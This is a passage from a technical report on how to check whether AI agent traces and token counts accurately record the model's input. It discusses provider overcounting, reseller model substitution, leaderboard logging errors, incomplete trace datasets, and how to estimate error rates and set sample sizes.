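None of the studies cited here documents a commercial provider deliberately overcounting tokens. The audit papers show that overcounting is possible and profitable, but they tested it on simulated providers or samples the researchers had altered. The user reports about Claude Code, Cursor and n8n aren't evidence of overcounting either, because client software can miscount or mislabel a provider's figures.

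The closest evidence concerns resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared official interfaces with ten commercial gateways and found downgraded models and pricing deviations. It leaves the causes to future work. A pricing deviation could result from a wrong price list or a different way of counting cached tokens, so it doesn't prove that anyone intended to overcharge.

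*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of commercial models, presents stronger evidence of deception, but about which model the customer gets. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers with the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Substitution isn't always deliberate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation. Someone checking a trace from a reseller should therefore confirm the model first, because a different model may have a different tokenizer and produce a residual even if the logged prompt is complete.

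### Using the counts to check a trace

Someone checking whether a trace contains the model's full input mostly needs the input count, which is the easiest count to verify independently. An inflated reasoning count would increase the bill but wouldn't change that call's residual.

Hidden reasoning can still affect a later input count. Some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness may send it back with the next request. If the provider then includes it in the prompt, the input count rises by more than the readable items in the log account for. For example, if a call used 1,000 reasoning tokens and the next prompt is 1,000 tokens longer than expected, the checker should look for an encrypted block in the request before concluding that the harness added an unlogged message. The block could account for the gap, but the checker can't read it to confirm the count.

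Overcounting by the provider can't explain a negative residual, such as the −3,488 tokens in call 3 of the invented run. Overcounting could hide a cut only if the provider added about as many tokens as the harness removed. Test prompts would reveal any regular excess, but not one that the provider applied only to selected requests.

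## How often the checks find a discrepancy

Published studies don't give a single figure for how often agent traces are wrong, because they count different things (tokens, calls, runs or whole accounts), allow different margins of error, and choose their cases differently. Bug reports, such as the one about Claude Code's session files, can't establish a rate either.

A short search found no study that measures what share of production traces misstate the prompt. The closest evidence comes from audits of leaderboards and published trace collections. Most of these audits check something easier, such as whether a field is present or a total is right.

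### One fault, three rates

The public dataset behind *TraceLab* has grown since the June paper. By 24 July 2026 it covered 8,058 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, with 665,453 model calls and 114.2 billion input tokens. Sessions averaged about 83 calls, and prompts averaged about 172,000 tokens.

Suppose that in half of these sessions the harness had added a 600-token reminder to one prompt, removed it before the next call and never logged it. The fault would affect 50% of sessions, 0.6% of calls and 0.002% of input tokens. The share of users affected could approach 100%, because the 52 users average 155 sessions each. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular trace needs the session rate, while someone estimating costs needs the token rate.

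The same effect appears in the June data. Compaction, which isn't an error, occurred in 9.7% of sessions but only 0.4% of calls.

### Two errors in a leaderboard's archive

The highest error rates come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a carefully maintained public archive of traces from agents run on shared benchmarks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed parts of HAL's results from the published files, without running any agent.

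Liu compared each run's reported token total with the tokens in its top-level spans. In 70 of 134 runs, the reported total was exactly twice as high because HAL's software had added up parent and child spans that recorded the same call. Another 46 runs had the right total, and the remaining 18 fitted neither pattern. The doubling also affected the cost of 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log. One run was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99, and either price would be believable for fifty tasks.

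The other error concerns TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL's record of each task includes a list of the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the raw logs and found that 68% of 2,334 records also included actions by the grader. The grader carries out a reference solution in the agent's environment to find out what the database should look like at the end, and this adds the grader's actions to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but its list contained the whole reference solution.

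An action replay could have revealed this, but a token count couldn't, because the grader's actions never went through the model. Liu replayed the records whose reference solution had at least two steps, not counting steps that end the task. The replays reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. The other 8% still didn't match, so these replays can fail for other reasons too.

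HAL's maintainers reproduced both errors and added warnings to the site, but the archived files were still unchanged on 3 November 2026.

These rates are high because one fault can repeat across hundreds of records. The sample includes many runs but only one recording system, and a paper about a system with no faults would have been less likely to be published. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because other evaluations combine the same kinds of software. That seems reasonable, but Liu infers it from how the errors arise rather than from a measured rate.

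### Missing fields in published collections

A completeness audit tests whether traces contain the fields a checker needs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection with text, which has 635,886 sessions of coding agents that GitHub runs on its own servers, from public repositories with at least ten stars. Almost all sessions (99.9%) record what triggered them, but 25.3% don't record the model, so it's unclear which tokenizer a checker should use for those. Just under 2% of sessions seem to have no log, judging by the total number of tool calls and the average for sessions with a log.

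The session record also often lacks the agent's context, such as a custom instruction file or a comment thread. Richards and colleagues note that this text often appears in the log instead, but may be hard to extract reliably.

*AgentLogs* includes failed sessions, which makes it more representative than a dataset that relies on volunteers. The paper notes that an earlier dataset, SWE-chat, covers only developers who installed a logging tool and committed its output, which favours successful sessions. However, GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the workflow runs in *AgentLogs*, so the paper's figures are weak evidence about other harnesses.

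*AgentLogs* would still be a good place to look for misstated prompts, because it has both text and token counts for each step. Even if the system prompt is missing from the log, a checker could compare the rise in the provider's count from one step to the next with the text the log shows was added.

Other collections don't let a checker recount tokens from the prompts. The examples in *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from agents in GitHub workflows, give the path and size of a prompt file but not the full prompt. *TraceLab* removes all message text to protect its users. A checker can confirm that its 109.2 billion cached tokens and 5.01 billion other input tokens add up to the stated total, but can't recount the tokens in any prompt. In the June version, *TraceLab* also had no reasoning-token counts for Claude, and it had valid timings for only 87.3% of Codex's tool calls.

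The harness largely determines how complete the token records are. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four harnesses with the same model, each 375 times with extra written instructions and 375 times without. They could separate fresh, cached and output tokens in every run of their own harness and in 720 of 750 Codex runs, but had only totals for Claude Code and Hermes. Claude Code's session files normally list cached tokens separately, but in this experiment it reached GPT-5.5 through a compatibility bridge, which may have lost the detail.

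A summary table in the same paper can cause a false alarm. For Codex without the extra instructions, the median fresh, cached and output tokens add up to 351,767, but the median total is 342,220. The difference isn't an error, because Lin and colleagues calculated each median separately, and separate medians needn't add up to the median total. Checking whether the columns add up requires individual runs or means.

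A field can also be present in every run and still be doubtful. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses in 300 trials and found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose reported only a total token count, which looks too low. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of tasks, or about 13,500 tokens per trial. Its trials averaged 18 turns, so each turn used about 750 tokens for input and output together. A coding agent that sends its instructions and history with every call would need far more. The equivalent figure for OpenCode, whose turn counts were available for 96 of 100 trials, is about 26,000 tokens per turn.

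Goose's total may therefore cover only one call, or leave out cached tokens. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, but they consider the ratio sound because both harnesses report totals. This reasoning is valid only if both totals cover the same calls.

### The measured rates

The table gives the share of cases with a discrepancy or a missing field. Subagents and summaries can split a run without any error, so the table leaves out the coding runs that He and colleagues couldn't join into one token sequence.

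| Check | Unit | Denominator | Rate | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported tokens against top-level spans (Liu) | run | 134 | 52% doubled | runs with logs on one leaderboard |
| Recorded actions against raw tool calls (Liu) | task record | 2,334 | 68% | all public airline records on that leaderboard |
| Action replay in AppWorld (Liu and Lu) | run | 71 | 41%; 4% with the random generator reset | every failed run in one archive |
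| Re-encoding of responses (Dong and Qin) | response | 2,048 per model and setting | 0–5.2% | new answers to maths problems |
| The same | token | all generated tokens | at most 0.08% | the same |
| Provider's total against its columns (Starace) | token | all tokens in an average attempt | 1–5% | one model's attempts at GAIA |
| Model name missing (Richards and colleagues) | session | 635,886 | 25.3% | public GitHub repositories |
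| Valid timing missing (*TraceLab*) | Codex tool call | 290,122 | 12.7% | the researchers' own use |
| Token breakdown missing in Codex (Lin and colleagues) | run | 750 | 4% | 75 benchmark tasks, repeated |
| Turn count missing in OpenCode (Vats and Golev) | trial | 100 | 4% | 50 random benchmark tasks, two models |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because none of the rows compares a production prompt with an independent record of what the model received, and several describe harmless differences, such as AppWorld's changing login tokens.

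### Tolerances and false alarms

A wide tolerance lowers the measured rate because small omissions pass. For an average prompt in the current *TraceLab* data, a tolerance of 1% is about 1,700 tokens. Omission of the hypothetical 600-token reminder would pass every time, so the measured rate would be zero instead of 50%. A tolerance of 100 tokens would catch the omission if the checker's own counts were that precise.

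False alarms raise the rate at which checks find discrepancies. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) analysed 28 days of one developer's work with Claude Code, which produced 31,901 requests recorded in Langfuse. Langfuse's database can hold several versions of the same row, and a query that doesn't remove the duplicates counts roughly 3% too many requests. Anyone who compared that count with the provider's would wrongly conclude that over 900 logged calls had never reached the provider.

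Even when false alarms are rare, a longer run is more likely to contain one. If a check wrongly flags one call in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in 8% of faultless 83-call runs.

Both effects fit into one formula. Let *p* be the true share of faulty runs, *s* the share of faulty runs that the check flags, and *f* the share of faultless runs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

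*m* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose that 5% of runs are faulty, and the check flags half of these and 3% of the rest. The measured rate is 2.5% + 2.85% = 5.35%. This is close to the truth only by luck, since the check missed half of the faulty runs and most of the runs it flagged are fine. A checker who knows *s* and *f* can solve for the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The checker can estimate *f* from test runs whose content is known. To estimate *s*, they can damage copies of good traces and count how many the check flags, as Khatchadourian did by deleting tool calls. This estimate applies only to the kind of damage tested, because a check that flags every deleted tool result may still miss a reworded one.

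### How many runs to check

When a survey finds no faults, the true rate may still be above zero. If a share *p* of all runs is faulty and the check always detects a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 clean runs, up to 5% of all runs could still be faulty. Lowering this upper bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the *n* runs checked is faulty, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 8% for 60 runs. If the check detects only half of all faults, the bound doubles, so it is 10% after 60 clean runs.

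The rule requires independent cases, and calls from the same run usually aren't independent because they share a harness, settings and history. Sixty clean runs of 83 calls each contain almost 5,000 clean calls, but they don't justify a bound of 3/5,000.

*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) describes a benchmark built from telemetry logs. A comparison with the raw source data found no mismatch in 261 records from 89 test episodes, though these are benchmark records, not agent traces. The upper bound on the mismatch rate would be 1.1% based on the number of records, or 3.4% based on the number of episodes. The second is safer if records from the same episode tend to be right or wrong together. Because the check covered the whole test set, either bound is relevant only to other episodes, and only if the test episodes resemble a random selection of them.

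Random selection matters more than the number of runs. In HAL's results for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs with one of the three harnesses had correct token totals. If these runs had been a random sample of the archive, they would have put the upper bound on the error rate at 26%, yet Liu found doubled totals in 52% of runs across the archive. The doubling depended on the harness and the model's provider, and most SciCode runs with the other two harnesses had about twice the correct cost.

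A survey should therefore sample each harness and provider separately, and start again after a major software update. This widens the bounds. If 60 clean runs are split equally among three harnesses, the upper bound on each harness's discrepancy rate is 14%.
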